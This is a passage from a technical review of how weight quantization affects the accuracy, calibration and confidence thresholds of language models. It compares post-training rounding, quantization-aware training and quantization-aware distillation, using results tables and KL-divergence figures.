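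Results from Khan and colleagues allow a similar comparison for text. The sizes in the table are calculated as if every weight were stored at the stated precision, but Khan and colleagues kept some weights, including the embedding table, at 16 bits, so the real savings would be smaller.

| Model | Approximate size | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16-bit | 1.2 GB | 49.4% | 0.182 | 0.687 |
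| Qwen3-1.7B, 6-bit | 1.3 GB | 68.3% | 0.242 | 0.782 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit | 0.9 GB | 61.8% | 0.284 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3-bit | 0.7 GB | 26.6% | 0.351 | 0.495 |

At 4 or 6 bits, the larger model is more accurate and ranks its answers better, but it is also more overconfident. Most of that overconfidence was there before quantization, since its ECE at 16 bits was already 0.240. An operator who switches to the larger model would therefore need a new threshold or a correction even without quantization. At 3 bits with plain rounding, however, the larger model does little better than chance.

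Other studies agree more about ranking and accuracy than about calibration. Tao and colleagues found that larger models generally had both lower ECE and higher AUROC, although the gains leveled off and Qwen3-8B was competitive with much larger models. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4-bit models did best for a given total number of bits, because an 8-bit model of the same size in memory has only half as many weights. But it found that the largest models at 4, 8 and 16 bits had worse calibration and uncertainty estimates. An operator can therefore use a larger model to get more accurate answers, and often a better ranking, but can't assume it will be better calibrated.

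For a given model, more bits usually keep the copy closer to the original, as the earlier 6-bit results showed. But *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* shows that, in models with fewer than 2 billion weights, answers from the 8-bit method in bitsandbytes can depend on which other questions are in the same batch. In six models, rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantization did. Rounding the activations appears to cause this, and the 4-bit NF4 copies didn't have the problem. An operator who chooses this 8-bit method should test it with batches like those in the live service.

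### Keeping the probabilities close to the original's

Some quantizers directly try to match the original model's output probabilities. *REAL-Q* (2026) looks for quantized weights that minimize the average KL divergence between the original and quantized models' outputs on the quantization sample. This goal is closer to preserving confidence than matching each layer's output is.

Adding KL divergence doesn't always help. *Sliced-Wasserstein Distribution Alignment Loss Improves the Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports modest gains that varied between precisions and datasets when it was added to OmniQuant, a quantizer that tunes its settings on a sample of data.

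KL divergence is also useful for comparing finished copies, but a limit that preserves accuracy may be too loose for a system that relies on a confidence threshold. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to models and found that they kept their accuracy as long as KL divergence stayed below 0.01. On a question with two options, a divergence of 0.01 can move a probability of 0.70 to about 0.63 or 0.76. The paper's quantizer gives different parts of the model between 4 and 8 bits each, so it can use extra memory without moving the whole model to 8 bits.

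The 0.01 is also an average, so confidence on some questions can shift much further. An operator who compares copies by KL divergence should measure it separately on questions near the service's threshold.

### Training with the rounding in place

The methods so far round the weights of a model that is already trained. **Quantization-aware training** trains the model further while it computes with rounded weights. The software keeps a high-precision copy of every weight, rounds it for each prediction and uses the resulting error to adjust the high-precision copy. After training, it stores only the rounded weights.

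Bouguerra and colleagues report the clearest calibration results. In their tests of CLIP-type image models, this kind of training lowered ECE slightly. They then retuned the models' similarity scale, which is much like fitting a temperature. This brought the fully quantized models' average ECE down to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the originals. The originals kept the scale from their first training, so the gap doesn't show that quantization itself improves calibration.

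A copy that is better calibrated in this way can still behave differently from the original. Among the models that became more accurate than their originals, those with larger gains also tended to differ more from the originals in how they represented images internally. The copy may therefore need new thresholds.

For language models, the evidence on calibration is much thinner, and Sharma's QLoRA comparison doesn't settle the matter. More recent work concentrates on **quantization-aware distillation**, which trains the copy to reproduce the original's probabilities instead of the words in a training text. For each token, it minimizes

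KL = Σ_y p_original(y) × ln(p_original(y) / p_copy(y))

where the sum runs over every possible next token y. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, compared the two kinds of training on Llama Nemotron Super, a model with 49 billion weights. NVFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format with a separate scale for every 16 values. They trained each copy on about 300 million tokens and tested it on 5,000 other texts. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token.

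| Model | KL divergence from original | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.408 |
| Quantization-aware training | 0.311 | 0.408 |
| Quantization-aware distillation | 0.004 | 0.416 |

Distillation keeps probabilities much closer to the original model's than ordinary training does, even though ordinary training matches the original's cross-entropy exactly and distillation is slightly off. If the original were evenly split between two tokens, ordinary training's divergence of 0.311 would correspond to a split of 0.84 and 0.16, and distillation's divergence of 0.004 to a split of about 0.54 and 0.46. An operator who wants to keep existing thresholds therefore has good reason to prefer distillation.

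Distillation also preserved abilities that quantization-aware training damaged. AceReason Nemotron 7B, which its developers had trained with reinforcement learning, solved 63.5% of the AIME 2025 mathematics problems at 16 bits and 58.7% after simple rounding to NVFP4. Quantization-aware training lowered the score to 46.1%, while distillation raised it to 62.0%.

The operator doesn't need the original training data. Distilling AceReason on code alone restored most of its lost accuracy in mathematics, and text that the original model had generated worked nearly as well as its training data. When Xin and colleagues distilled a 9-billion-weight model from a 12-billion-weight model in the same family, it did slightly worse on all three tests they report than when they distilled it from the original.

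The main drawback is the amount of data and memory required. Xin and colleagues used between 300 million and 6 billion tokens, depending on the model, while a typical GPTQ sample has about 262,000. Training every weight also requires keeping both the original model and the trainable copy in memory. *QATFactory* (2026), a software framework for this kind of training, offers a less demanding version that trains only small added matrices.

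Xin and colleagues measured accuracy and KL divergence, but not ECE or error-detection AUROC. They averaged the divergence over all the tokens in a text, most of which have nothing to do with whether an answer is right. A distilled copy therefore still needs the same threshold test as any other copy. Like any faithful copy, it will also tend to reproduce the original model's overconfidence.
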